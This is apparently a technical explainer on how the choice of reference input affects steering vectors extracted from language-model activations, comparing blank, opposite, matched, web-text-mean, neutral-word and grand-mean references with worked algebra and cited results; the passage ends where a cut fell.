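# Choosing reference inputs for extracting steering directions in language models

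## What a steering direction is and how the reference enters it

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. An engineer picks a behaviour, such as a warmer tone, finds a list of numbers that corresponds to it inside the model, and adds that list to the model's internal state. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) mentions early uses such as making text more "loving", having a model supply the capital of a country, and improving truthfulness.

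Engineers usually find a steering direction by subtraction. They record the model's internal state on a text that shows or calls for the behaviour (the target input), then subtract the state recorded on a second text (the reference input). The result depends on the reference as much as on the target. If the reference is cheerful, about football, or formatted as a numbered list, that peculiarity enters the direction with its sign reversed, and steering then adds it to the model's internal state on every text the model processes. Calculating how much of it ends up there takes a little vector arithmetic and some idea of what the internal state contains.

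### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. It holds a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token, and every layer changes that vector. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an activation contains hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

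A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector they received. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the name "residual stream" to this adding, since a layer could just as well have replaced its input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the activation as a running sum, which in words comes to this:

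activation after layer L = starting vector of the token + everything that attention and the MLPs added in layers 1 to L

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025).

Anyone with access to a model's activations can steer it by adding a vector to the running sum, and the later layers will process the altered sum like any other. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever enters the stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, though they saw hints that some components do delete information. An unwanted part of a steering vector therefore will not fade by itself before the output, and attention can copy it to later tokens.

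### Adding a vector

The whole intervention fits in one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer and position, v is the steering vector, and α is a number the engineer sets to make the steering stronger or weaker. A steering direction is the direction of v, regardless of its length.

In the simplest case v is the activation on one target input minus the activation on one reference input. More often engineers write many contrast pairs, in which the two texts should differ only in the behaviour of interest, and average the differences. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) gives the usual formula for N pairs:

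v = (1/N) × the sum, over all pairs, of (activation on the target input − activation on the reference input)

Averaging the differences gives the same v as subtracting the mean activation on the reference inputs from the mean activation on the target inputs, so v is also the difference in means. Pairing helps an engineer write well-matched texts, but shuffling the references among the targets would give the same vector.

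The length of the push depends on both α and the length of the steering vector. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the experimenters gave a model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept word, and took the activation at the last token. They did this for 500 concept words, subtracting from each activation the mean activation over 100 unrelated common nouns. In Gemma3-27B, a Google model whose activations have 5,376 numbers, they mostly worked at layer 37 with α = 4. The vectors had a mean length of 4,664, so the typical push had a length of roughly 18,700. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves its vectors at whatever length the subtraction produces. It rescales them to a common length only to compare extraction methods, because otherwise a method could look better just by producing longer vectors. The reference also affects the vector's length, as the algebra below shows.

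### Cosine similarity and projection

The dot product of two vectors is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. Two measures for comparing vectors are based on it.

The projection of a vector onto a direction is its dot product with a vector of length 1 in that direction. It measures how far the vector extends in that direction, in the same units as the activations. If the direction represents a concept, the projection of an activation onto it approximates how strongly the concept is present. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists projection onto a difference in means as one way to detect an unwanted concept in an activation.

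The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. A steering vector's cosine with the intended direction measures how closely the vector keeps to that direction, while its projection onto that direction measures how strongly it steers along it. A vector can have an adequate projection and still have a low cosine if it also has large components in other directions.

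### What an activation contains

Jorgensen and colleagues split an activation x into three terms. With the letters changed slightly, so that v can go on meaning the steering vector:

x = af + b + c

The vector f is the direction of the wanted feature, and the number a is the amount of that feature in this text. The offset b is common to all text. The remainder c is particular to this text, and Jorgensen and colleagues call it noise. The name fits their aim of averaging c away, but it can mislead anyone choosing a reference, because c includes the text's topic, mood, format and everything else about it that the engineer did not ask for.

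The offset can be very large. If activations spread evenly around zero, two picked at random would have a cosine near 0. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) averages the cosine over 5,000 random pairs and, for six representative models, reports means from 0.86 in BLOOM-560M to 0.99 in Qwen3-8B and two others. At 0.99, activations from unrelated texts are nearly indistinguishable by raw cosine. Jorgensen and colleagues found a substantial offset in the GPT-2 family, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX but a much lower one in Llama-2, so an engineer should measure it in the model being used.

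*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) gives some idea of what such an offset hides. For the activation vectors of 169 demographic groups, the length of the mean vector was 0.950 times the vectors' average length, where 1 would mean that they all point the same way. Subtracting the mean raised the pooled correlation with survey data on those groups from 0.185 to 0.301 at layer 17. But the correlation fell slightly within each of the three kinds of group where the paper tried this subtraction, so removing the offset does not improve every comparison.

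One source of the offset is a handful of enormous entries in the activation vector. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that these values can be as much as 100,000 times larger than others, stay roughly constant whatever the input, and act like a fixed bias. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in two entries of the vector, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports the same constancy of direction in Qwen3-4B, which has no dedicated starting token. Part of the "common" offset b in the formula is therefore specific to certain positions in the text, and it will cancel in a subtraction only if both activations come from the same layer and from comparable positions.

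*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) makes that explicit with a finer split into a global mean, a term for the position, a term for the context (the text as a whole) and a residual. On a corpus of web text, the position term was 0.84 of the size of the centred activations in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2. The context terms are relevant to c because they form clusters by topic. In GPT-2, two context terms from the same cluster had an average cosine of 0.44, against 0.10 for two from different clusters. A text's topic therefore has a clear effect on its activations, and subtracting a reference also subtracts the effect of the reference's topic.

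### What one reference leaves behind

Take a target input with amount p of the wanted feature and particular content c, and a reference input with amount q and particular content d:

target = pf + b + c

reference = qf + b + d

Subtracting gives the steering vector:

v = (p − q)f + (c − d)

Subtracting the reference removes the offset b, which is the main benefit of using any reference. Even a badly chosen one does this, provided the layer and position match. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, subtract a baseline over 100 words for the same reason, since the component shared by all words otherwise dominates the cosines.

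The wanted feature's component of the vector is proportional to p − q. This component shrinks if the reference also shows some of the behaviour, and it is zero if the reference shows the behaviour as much as the target does.

Then there is c − d. Any content that the two texts have in common drops out here along with b. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) relies on this: an activation holds information about the token itself as well as its context, so the method matches each target activation with the most similar one from the other dataset before subtracting, in order to isolate the contextual difference. Content that the texts do not share stays. Put the vector into the steering formula and the leftovers appear as separate terms:

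h′ = h + α(p − q)f + αc − αd

The last two terms do not depend on h, so the engineer adds the same αc − αd whether the later input is a legal contract or a joke. The minus sign means that the model moves away from whatever the reference was about. Raising α to get more of the behaviour also scales up the unwanted reference content by the same factor, so no choice of α can fix a bad direction. A non-neutral component is a part of the reference's content, such as its topic or tone, that remains in the direction but was not part of the intended contrast.

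### What averaging removes

Now let there be k references instead of one, and split the particular content of each into a piece s that all of them share and a piece u of its own. Their average content is

s + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ)/k

If the u's are independent and scatter around zero, they partly cancel. When each has a typical length σ, the average of k of them has a typical length of σ/√k, which is σ/2 with four references and σ/10 with a hundred. Jorgensen and colleagues assume the same independence for their noise terms, which lets them treat an average over many texts as the feature plus the offset. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) recommends averaging over several baselines for a similar reason. It observes that a contrast between two items rarely lies along a single axis, and that averaging over baselines that share the intended axis cancels the others.

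Averaging over more references does not shrink the shared piece s. A hundred references from one template all contain that template, so their average does too. Adding more references of the same kind makes the vector more reproducible but no more correct, and the reduced scatter makes the error harder to notice.

Averaging over target inputs removes what is peculiar to each, but f by definition includes everything they share, whether or not the engineer intended it. Jorgensen and colleagues used a dataset of loving text that came from a single request to GPT-3.5 for a four-line paragraph, and two of the samples they print open with nearly the same line about a light that brightens someone's day. The average over this dataset presumably contains both affection and short rhymed verse addressed to "you". A reference set of four-line verses without affection would remove the verse, while ordinary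 web text would leave most of it in.

### An example with three coordinates

Suppose a model's activations had only three numbers, and each had one meaning: the amount of the target behaviour, the amount of sadness, and the common offset. The target input has the activation (4, 1, 10). It shows the behaviour strongly and is slightly sad, and like every text it has an offset of 10. The ideal steering vector would point along the target axis, (1, 0, 0). What comes out depends on the reference:

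| Reference | Activation subtracted | Steering vector | Cosine with target axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 10) | 0.37 |
| One text, as sad as the target | (0, 1, 10) | (4, 0, 0) | 1.00 |
| One cheerful text | (0, −3, 10) | (4, 4, 0) | 0.71 |
| One very sad text | (0, 3, 10) | (4, −2, 0) | 0.89 |
| Four texts, sadness 1, −3, 2 and 0 | (0, 0, 10) | (4, 1, 0) | 0.97 |
| Four cheerful texts, sadness −2, −4, −1 and −5 | (0, −3, 10) | (4, 4, 0) | 0.71 |

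With no reference, the vector is mostly offset. Its length is √(16 + 1 + 100), or about 10.8, so its cosine with the target axis is 4/10.8, or about 0.37. Layers rescale an activation before they use it, so the offset weakens the target behaviour even though the third coordinate is idle. Adding the vector to a neutral later input, (0, 0, 10), gives (4, 1, 20), whose cosine with the target axis is 0.20. The clean vector would give (4, 0, 10), with a cosine of 0.37.

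Using the cheerful text as the reference adds sadness to the steering vector, though it is easy to get the sign wrong. The text's sadness is −3, and subtracting that from the target's 1 gives 4. An engineer who wanted formality would therefore get a vector with equal parts formality and sadness. Adding it to the neutral input gives (4, 4, 10). Adding it to a later cheerful input, (0, −4, 10), gives (4, 0, 10), which removes the cheer. The very sad reference has the opposite effect and makes the model more cheerful.

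All six vectors have a projection of exactly 4 onto the target axis, so they would all pass a check that measured only how much of the wanted behaviour each one contains.

The moods of the four mixed references cancel exactly, though those of real texts would cancel only roughly. The remaining 1 comes from the target input, and adding more mixed references won't remove it. More target inputs would remove it if their moods varied, and so would a reference with the same mood as the target. This is why the single matched text in the second row does better than the four mixed ones, and it is the argument for using contrast pairs. In a real model, however, nobody can look up the sadness coordinate to confirm the match, and even a small mismatch enters the vector at full size. The last row also has four references, but the extra ones don't help because all four are cheerful.

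### What has to be true for the algebra to hold

At the chosen layer, the engineer adds α times (target minus reference), using the same vector for every later input. Describing this step requires no theory of how activations represent concepts. Interpreting the vector as sadness assumes that the offset shared by target and reference cancels, that the remainder is sadness, and that it will act as sadness in a text about something else.

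These readings rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction and adding the direction adds the concept. In the strong version, every concept works this way and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions, while in the weak version only some concepts do. Barez and colleagues count the success of steering as evidence for the weak version but cite counterexamples to the strong one, including features that interact nonlinearly or spread over several subspaces. They conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, also see much stronger support for the weak version. They warn that where linearity fails, changing one attribute can alter others unpredictably, and settings that work for one problem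 may not work for another.

Even if each concept has its own direction, the contributions of several concepts may not add up. Song and Zhong need a residual term for what their separate averages for position and context miss. A cheerful text about football may well contain something that neither cheerfulness nor football contributes alone, and this would remain after a subtraction that matched both.

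The example also puts the concepts' directions at right angles, which may not hold in a real model. Models probably represent more features than they have dimensions, in which case the directions must overlap somewhat. Among the concept vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the average cosine between pairs was 0.032, but the standard deviation was 0.281, so cosines around 0.3 or -0.3 are common. With that much overlap, leftover sadness would also change the steering vector's projection onto the target direction, so steering would add the wrong amount of the target concept as well as some sadness.

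Finally, the sums describe a single layer, but the output also depends on all the layers after it. The running-sum formula leaves out layer normalisation, the rescaling step. Barez and colleagues justify this by treating the step as roughly a change of scale for a fixed input. But steering applies one vector to many inputs, and the scale differs among them. The same αv therefore has more weight in some texts than in others, which may be one reason a vector can work on one input and do little on another.

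## Choosing what to subtract

Any reference read at a matching layer and position cancels the common offset, so the choice among references depends on the term c − d, that is, on how much of the target's incidental content the reference shares and how much content of its own it adds. An engineer can subtract nothing, a blank prompt, an opposite, a matched text, the mean of broad text, a list of neutral words, or the grand mean of several concepts. The available material usually rules out some of these before the engineer considers quality.

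### Activation Addition

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, introduced a procedure that needs only two short prompts. They call it Activation Addition. With "Love" as the target and "Hate" as the reference, it goes like this:

1. Pad the shorter prompt on the right with whitespace until both prompts have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activation at a chosen layer for every token position.
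3. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, position by position.
4. Multiply the differences by a coefficient, the α of the steering formula.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt up to the chosen layer, add the scaled differences to the activations there, starting at the front of the prompt, and let the remaining layers finish.

The result is a short sequence of vectors, one per position. In GPT-2-XL, which most of the paper's experiments use, the first vector is always zero because the tokenizer puts an end-of-text token at the start of both prompts, and that token has the same activation in each.

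Unmodified GPT-2-XL continues the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it tells the reader how beautiful they are. Such examples only show that the effect is possible, since Turner and colleagues tried prompt pairs until they found good ones and usually printed the most compelling of three completions. In a larger test over 1,000 prompts, the same vector lowered the toxicity score of continuations by OPT-6.7B from 0.134 to 0.112, and by LLaMA-3-8B from 0.114 to 0.108. In another, on negative film reviews, it raised the share that LLaMA-3 continued in a positive tone from 0.417 to 0.669, but it also raised a measure of disfluency from 6.1 to 15.2. All of the larger tests subtracted "Hate", so they don't show how much the choice of reference contributed.

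Turner and colleagues added "Anger" minus "Calm" at layer 20 with a coefficient of 10, which made the added vector nearly ten times as long as the activation it was added to. They estimate that the steering vector accounts for about 90% of the altered activation. At that strength, even a small amount of unwanted content from the reference input matters.

### Subtracting nothing

The simplest steering vector is the target activation itself. It is always available, and it cancels nothing.

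Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over three sets of stories (fantasy, science fiction and sports) and multiplied each average by the model's output matrix to find its highest-scoring tokens. At layer 29 the top five were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". Each average contained information about genre, but a much larger shared offset masked it. After they subtracted the mean activation over ordinary web text, the highest-scoring tokens included "enchanted" and "mystical" for fantasy, "humankind" and "interstellar" for science fiction, and "victorious" and "triumph" for sports.

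It is unclear why models have this offset. ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, guesses that it lets them represent how strong a feature is. Layer normalisation discards the length of an activation, so without an offset, the next layer would receive the same input for a weak feature as for a strong one. With a fixed offset, a stronger feature makes up a larger share of the activation.

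Turner and colleagues report in an appendix that adding the "Love" activation alone is less effective than adding "Love" minus "Hate". Their example again uses the prompt "I hate you because", and this time the steered model produced a stream of abuse. An engineer might reasonably decide not to rely on this example, because it is a single completion with steering at layer 10, while the same appendix gives layer 6 as the best for the Love vector. The example also has a blank second prompt, which step 1 would pad with whitespace, so it may test subtracting a blank reference rather than subtracting nothing.

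### A blank or padded prompt

A blank prompt takes no effort to write and doesn't require the engineer to identify the opposite of the behaviour. Subtracting it cancels the offset and keeps all of the target's content, including its topic, tone and wording. This suits a target such as "weddings", where the engineer wants to steer towards the topic itself.

The wedding vector is the best-tested case. Turner and colleagues subtracted a blank prompt from "weddings", added the difference to GPT-2-XL and counted completions that contained a wedding-related word. At the best layer, more than 90% did, compared with about 2% without steering. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Steering multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on wedding-related sentences and by 0.994 on unrelated ones, so it barely affected how well the model predicted unrelated text. Putting the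 word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead multiplied perplexity by 0.890 on wedding-related sentences and by 1.132 on unrelated ones.

The same experiments offer rare evidence of how the reference itself affects a steering direction. The tokens whose probability rose most were nearly all about weddings, with "bride" becoming about five times as likely. The tokens whose probability fell most ("Image", "BP", "Apple", "journalists") have no obvious theme. Subtracting a reference with its own topic should have made a recognisable group of related words less likely, but subtracting whitespace apparently did not have this effect.

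Turner and colleagues recommend repeated whitespace tokens when a neutral reference is necessary. They found that the end-of-text token works notably poorly, but give no reason. One possible explanation is the massive activations that Sun and colleagues found at the starting token of a text. GPT-2's end-of-text token also comes at the start of a text, so its activation may contain huge values that an ordinary word's activation lacks, and subtracting it would put those values into the steering vector.

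Whitespace is also not the same as neutral text. Long runs of blanks occur in tables, code and badly converted documents, and whatever the model computes about those is subtracted from the vector. This seems to do little harm when the target is one word, but the mismatch is bigger when the target is several sentences, because its grammar, register and subject all stay in the vector when the reference has none of them.

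### An opposite prompt

The natural reading of "Love" minus "Hate" is that "Hate" serves as a baseline. ojorgensen argues that it does two jobs at once. Write each activation as a feature plus the common offset, which the post calls the centre:

love activation − hate activation = (love + centre) − (hate + centre) = love − hate

Subtracting "Hate" from "Love" removes the centre as usual. The resulting vector adds love and reduces hate, so the reference has also become a second target with the opposite sign. If love and hate were exact opposites along one direction, subtracting "Hate" would only make the vector longer, but if they are separate features, it adds a second instruction. Jorgensen and colleagues later hypothesised that this unintended centring may be part of why subtracting an opposite works. The post states that no systematic experiment supports it, and its comparisons are only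 single completions and lists of favoured tokens.

An invented example with three coordinates (warmth, hostility and emotional intensity) illustrates the difference. Without the offset, "Love" is (4, 0, 3), "Hate" is (0, 4, 3) and whitespace is (0, 0, 0).

| Steering vector | Value | Added to a hostile text (0, 4, 3) | Added to a neutral text (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Love" minus "Hate" | (4, −4, 0) | (4, 0, 3) | (4, −4, 0) |
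| "Love" minus whitespace | (4, 0, 3) | (4, 4, 6) | (4, 0, 3) |

On the hostile text, the opposite reference fully turns hate into love. The whitespace reference leaves the hostility in place and doubles the intensity, which might be why "Love" without "Hate" produced abuse after "I hate you because". On the neutral text, the whitespace reference works better. There is no hostility to remove, so the opposite reference pushes that coordinate to a negative value that ordinary text may never reach. It also adds none of the intensity that goes with affection, because love and hate are both intense. An opposite reference cancels whatever the two extremes have in common, even when that is part of the wanted behaviour.

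A vector of this kind runs from one pole to the other, but its construction doesn't identify the neutral point between them. This may not matter for making text warmer, but it does for a correction vector, because the engineer needs to know how far to move before the correction overshoots.

In one example, ojorgensen gives GPT-2 Small a prompt about a boy kicking a football and adds a steering vector equal to the average activation over fantasy stories minus the average over sports stories. The resulting story drops football and moves to a lake, a magical creature and an enchanted land. Some of that change comes from adding fantasy and some from subtracting sport, but one completion isn't enough to tell how much each contributed. A user who wanted a fantasy story about football would have needed a different reference.

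The second pole is sometimes useful. Toxicity is close in meaning to "Hate", so a vector that moves away from hate is a sensible tool for reducing toxicity. Other targets, such as fantasy or the task of naming a country's capital, have no opposite to subtract.

### A prompt matched in all but the behaviour

A matched reference repeats the target text and changes only the part that shows the behaviour. Subtracting it cancels the offset, topic, format and tone, which make up most of c. Of the single references, it is the most likely to isolate one difference, but it is only an option when someone can write such a text.

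If activations are subtracted token by token, the two inputs have to match token by token as well. Turner and colleagues paired "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" with "The Eiffel Tower is in France", which differ only in the last word. A language model computes each activation only from the tokens up to that point, so the differences are exactly zero before the last word. With steering at coefficient 10, GPT-2-XL's output directed visitors to the Vatican.

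Another pair from the same paper subtracts "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly". The resulting vector made GPT-2-XL talk about weddings, even though both sentences mention them. The topic probably failed to cancel because the extra words "do not" shift the rest of the reference by two tokens. "Weddings" in the target then lines up with "talk" in the reference, and "weddings" in the reference lines up with padding in the target. The topic is therefore added at one position and subtracted at another. The pair worked partly by accident, and even one inserted word can undo a match in this way. Averaging over positions, or reading both texts at a comparable final token, avoids this problem. A narrower option is to match only the end of the prompts, just before the position where activations are read.

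Even when two prompts are well matched, subtracting one from the other leaves the wording of their difference in the steering vector. Turner and colleagues tried to stop GPT-2-XL from describing injuries with the pair "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt" and "I talk about people getting hurt". Given a story in which a rock flies at a child, the steered model wrote that the rock was never talked about. The vector still contained the word "NEVER" and its literal meaning. An engineer can dilute such wording by writing many pairs that express the same contrast in different words.

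These pairs are weak evidence of how reliable matching is in general. On Llama-1-13B, the Eiffel Tower and injury vectors failed, but so did "Anger" minus "Calm", which subtracts an opposite.

### The mean of broad text

In 2023, extracting a steering vector usually required an opposite of the target behaviour or a short description of it. Jorgensen and colleagues wanted to use only a set of texts that show the behaviour. Their method, mean-centring, takes the mean activation over those texts and subtracts the mean activation over a sample of ordinary text. They sampled 200 web texts, each under 500 tokens, from a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data and averaged over all token positions.

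They tested it first on toxicity. GPT-2 Small continued 95 toxic comments, each cut off halfway, under five conditions:

- no steering
- the average activation over the loving texts, with nothing subtracted
- the same average minus the web-text mean
- the average over non-toxic comments minus the web-text mean
- "Love" minus "Hate", from Activation Addition

Jorgensen and colleagues searched for the settings that minimised toxicity under each method, then used one classifier to score the continuations for positive sentiment and another to score them for toxicity. They report that the loving texts with the mean subtracted did best on both scores, ahead of the same texts without subtraction. The non-toxic comments reduced toxicity but did not make the output much more cheerful.

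Only the reference differs between the loving texts with and without subtraction, so comparing them isolates its effect. Mean-centring's advantage over Activation Addition is harder to interpret, because mean-centring averaged hundreds of texts while Activation Addition used two words. The paper calls mean-centring superior in some places and comparable in others, and it gives these results as plots without a table of values.

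The second test used story genre, which has no obvious opposite. GPT-3.5 wrote 200 short stories in each of the three genres. GPT-2 Small then received the first half of a story in one genre and continued it for 80 tokens while steered towards another. To score the output, Jorgensen and colleagues counted word stems that appeared at least twice in one genre's stories and never in the others'. In all three comparisons, steering made the new genre's words more frequent and the old genre's words less frequent. The test compared mean-centring only with the unsteered model, so it shows that mean-centring works but not that it works better than another reference.

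The firmest quantitative evidence comes from function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, when the prompt contains only the input. The basic method is to average the activations on prompts that demonstrate the task. Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted the mean activation on web text from that average in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At layer 15, this raised accuracy across six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from two tasks, country to capital and English to French, while antonyms, capitalisation, past tense and plurals improved slightly.

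Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, repeated the test with the same kind of tasks and the same 200 web texts. For each task they built 100 prompts of ten example pairs, leaving out the last answer, and read the activation at the final colon. They searched over layers and coefficients separately for each method, so the gains do not depend on a setting that happened to favour one of them:

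| Task on GPT-J | Nothing subtracted | Web-text mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.54% | 31.20% |
| Capitalisation | 93.16% | 95.00% |
| Country to capital | 32.04% | 63.90% |
| English to French | 18.88% | 34.32% |
| Present to past tense | 69.66% | 83.32% |

Subtracting a reference improved performance on all five tasks and nearly doubled it on the country-to-capital task. Capitalisation worked almost as well without one, so an uncentred vector can work well when the task is easy enough.

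Postmus and Abreu mainly studied a different intervention, the conceptor, which is a matrix built from all the target activations. It rescales an activation along the directions in which the target activations spread. Without mean-centring, it reached 81.62% on the country-to-capital task, and it beat the centred vectors on every task. A steering vector may therefore miss information in the spread of the target activations that no choice of reference can recover.

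Mean-centring subtracts the mean activation over ordinary web text, which leaves in any style or format that the target texts share, like the verse form of the loving texts. The function vectors are an extreme case. Every target activation comes from a colon at the end of a list, while the reference averages over every position in ordinary prose, so the difference must include a good deal of information about colons and lists as well as capitals.

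Averaging over all positions causes a separate problem if the texts differ in length. The starting token has a weight of 1/50 in the mean of a 50-token text, but 1/400 in the mean of a 400-token text. If the model has massive activations at that token, they will not fully cancel when one mean is subtracted from the other, and the remainder may be larger than the difference due to the behaviour. Leaving the starting token out of both averages is a simple precaution.

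Jorgensen and colleagues also found that mean-centring did not help at every layer of GPT-J, and that the size of the offset did not predict which layers it would help. Their main results come from models from 2019 and 2021. These results are good evidence that subtracting some estimate of the offset works better than subtracting nothing, but weak evidence that 200 web pages give the best estimate for a current chat model, whose inputs look quite different from web pages.

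### A list of neutral words

When the target is a single concept, the reference can be a list of words instead of web pages. Like *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, *Steering Awareness* (2025) takes each concept's activation at the last token of a "Tell me about" prompt. It does this about two thirds of the way through the model, then subtracts the mean activation over 152 neutral words. The method produced vectors for 500 concepts in each of seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

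The words name household objects, food, tools, materials and landscape features, including "table", "chair", "painting" and "drawing". If they go through the same prompt as the concept, subtracting their activations also cancels the effects of the template and of reading at that position, which subtracting web text or whitespace would not do.

The average keeps whatever the words have in common, and nearly all of them name concrete, everyday things. This helps with a target such as "violin", because subtracting the average removes what violins share with other physical objects and leaves what relates to music. For "justice" or "running", the subtraction also makes the vector point away from physical objects and perhaps away from nouns. A better list would contain other abstract nouns for "justice" and other verbs for "running". No single list can be neutral for all 500 concepts, because neutrality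 depends on the target.

A worry that turns out to be harmless is overlap. Some of the neutral words, such as "apple" and "hammer", are also among the target concepts. If the target is one of n words in the reference and goes through the same prompt, then

target − mean of all n words = ((n − 1)/n) × (target − mean of the other words)

With a reference of n words, the vector keeps its direction for any n but loses 1/n of its length. The loss is less than 1% for 152 words, but would matter more for two or three.

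The same paper compares its difference in means with other ways of extracting a direction by testing whether a model that had learned to report injected difference-in-means vectors would also detect vectors from other methods. The difference between geometric medians had a cosine of 0.937 to the original direction, and the model detected 96% of these vectors. Cluster centres did about as well, with a cosine of 0.913 and a detection rate of 96%. Classifiers trained to separate the concept from the neutral words gave cosines from 0.699 to 0.856 and detection rates from 64% to 91%. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most, gave a cosine of only 0.287 and a detection rate of 1%.

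None of this measures how well the vectors steer, but the cosines show that methods that compare the averages of the two groups, or look for a boundary between them, mostly find similar directions. Switching from a mean to a median is therefore unlikely to fix a vector with a badly chosen reference. The paper compares extraction methods, not reference sets, so it doesn't show how household objects would compare with whitespace or web text as a reference.

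Sharing one reference among all the concepts also leaves the same component from the household objects in every vector, so a model could be learning partly to notice that component rather than the injected concept. Subtracting a mean over the concepts themselves would remove the shared component.

### The grand mean of several concepts

That mean over the concepts is the grand mean. Average the activations for each concept separately, then average those averages, so that a concept with a thousand texts counts no more than one with fifty. With K concepts and class averages m₁ to m_K:

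g = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_K)/K

and the vector for concept k is m_k − g.

The grand mean cancels everything that all the concepts share, whether or not the engineer has noticed it. If GPT-3.5 wrote all the texts from the same request, its habits cancel, and so does the format. The web-text mean would leave both in. The price is that each concept now has the others as a reference. Written out, the vector for concept k is

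((K − 1)/K) × (m_k − the mean of the other class averages)

With two concepts, subtracting the grand mean gives half the difference between them, so the vector points toward one concept and away from the other, as it would with an opposite prompt. With fifty concepts, each of the others has a weight of only −1/50, so no single one acts as a second target, but their common tendency still does. If nine of twelve emotions in a set are unpleasant, the grand mean is unpleasant, and subtracting it adds some cheerfulness to every vector. If all the concepts are emotions, subtracting the mean also removes what they share, which is being emotional at all. This helps distinguish joy from pride but makes the vectors poorly suited to making a flat text more emotional.

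Switching from any other shared reference to the grand mean adds the same vector to every concept vector. This preserves the difference between any two of them, such as joy minus pride, but changes their lengths, their cosine similarities with one another and their effects when added to a text's activations.

Few measurements show how this choice affects the vector. ojorgensen compares two sports vectors in GPT-2 XL. Subtracting the general mean from the mean for sports stories gave a vector that favoured tokens such as "swirling", "clenched", "pounding" and "longing", which belong more to dramatic storytelling than to sport. Subtracting the mean over stories of different genres instead gave one that favoured "applause", "spectators", "scoreboard" and "Wembley". The algebra predicts this difference, since subtracting the mixed stories cancels the storytelling. But the contrast may be partly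 accidental, because the post places its vectors at layer 29, whereas the later mean-centring paper prints the same "swirling, clenched" list for layer 1 and much sportier words for layer 29. Contrastive covariance steering and a set of emotion vectors also start by subtracting a grand mean and then remove further content.

A grand mean requires several concepts extracted with the same kind of text and the same reading position. An engineer with only one behaviour can generate texts for a dozen unrelated behaviours from the same request and average their activations as the reference.

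### Matching the reference to the material

Turner and colleagues, Jorgensen and colleagues, and Postmus and Abreu each tried only a few kinds of reference, and none of their experiments compares all of these kinds on the same task. The recommendations below therefore rest as much on algebra as on measurements. When two references are possible, extracting a vector with each takes a few runs of the model, and a low cosine similarity between the vectors suggests that the reference is contributing a lot.

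| Material available | Reference to try first | What is likely to stay in the vector |
|---|---|---|
| One word or short phrase | Repeated whitespace of the same token length | The phrase's own tone and wording |
| A phrase with a clear opposite, for use on texts that lean towards that opposite | The opposite phrase | A push away from the opposite, even where it is absent |
| Texts that someone can rewrite without the behaviour | The rewritten texts, matched in length and format | The wording that expresses the difference |
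| One concept that fits into a template | Neutral words of the same kind, in the same template | Whatever the neutral words have in common |
| Several concepts or behaviours with texts in one format | The grand mean | A push away from the set's overall leaning |
| Texts that show the behaviour, and the means to generate more | Texts from the same request without the behaviour | Side effects of changing the request |
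| Texts that show the behaviour, and nothing comparable | The mean of broad text, without starting tokens | Style, format and topic common to the target texts |

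## Choosing the text and the token position to read from

Before subtracting, an engineer who has chosen a kind of reference must also choose which text to run the model on and which tokens to read activations from. Suppose the target behaviour is writing with many emoji. The engineer could run the model on an instruction to use emoji followed by a question, on the same text with an emoji-heavy answer added, or on the answer alone. The engineer could then take the activation at the last token or average over all tokens. The token or tokens used are called the readout position. The reference needs the same format and readout position as the target. If the target text includes an answer and the reference doesn't, the vector will also contain whatever distinguishes a finished answer from an unanswered question.

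The last token's activation can carry information about all the preceding text, but it also reflects the token's own role, such as ending a sentence. Averaging activations over all tokens reduces these local effects but can also dilute the wanted feature. If only 20 of 200 tokens carry that feature, its strength in the average is a tenth of its average strength on those 20 tokens.

### Six ways to read the same example

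Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared all six combinations. They used three instruction-following models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 20 target behaviours in four families:

- mentioning an everyday thing, such as dogs or coffee (11 targets)
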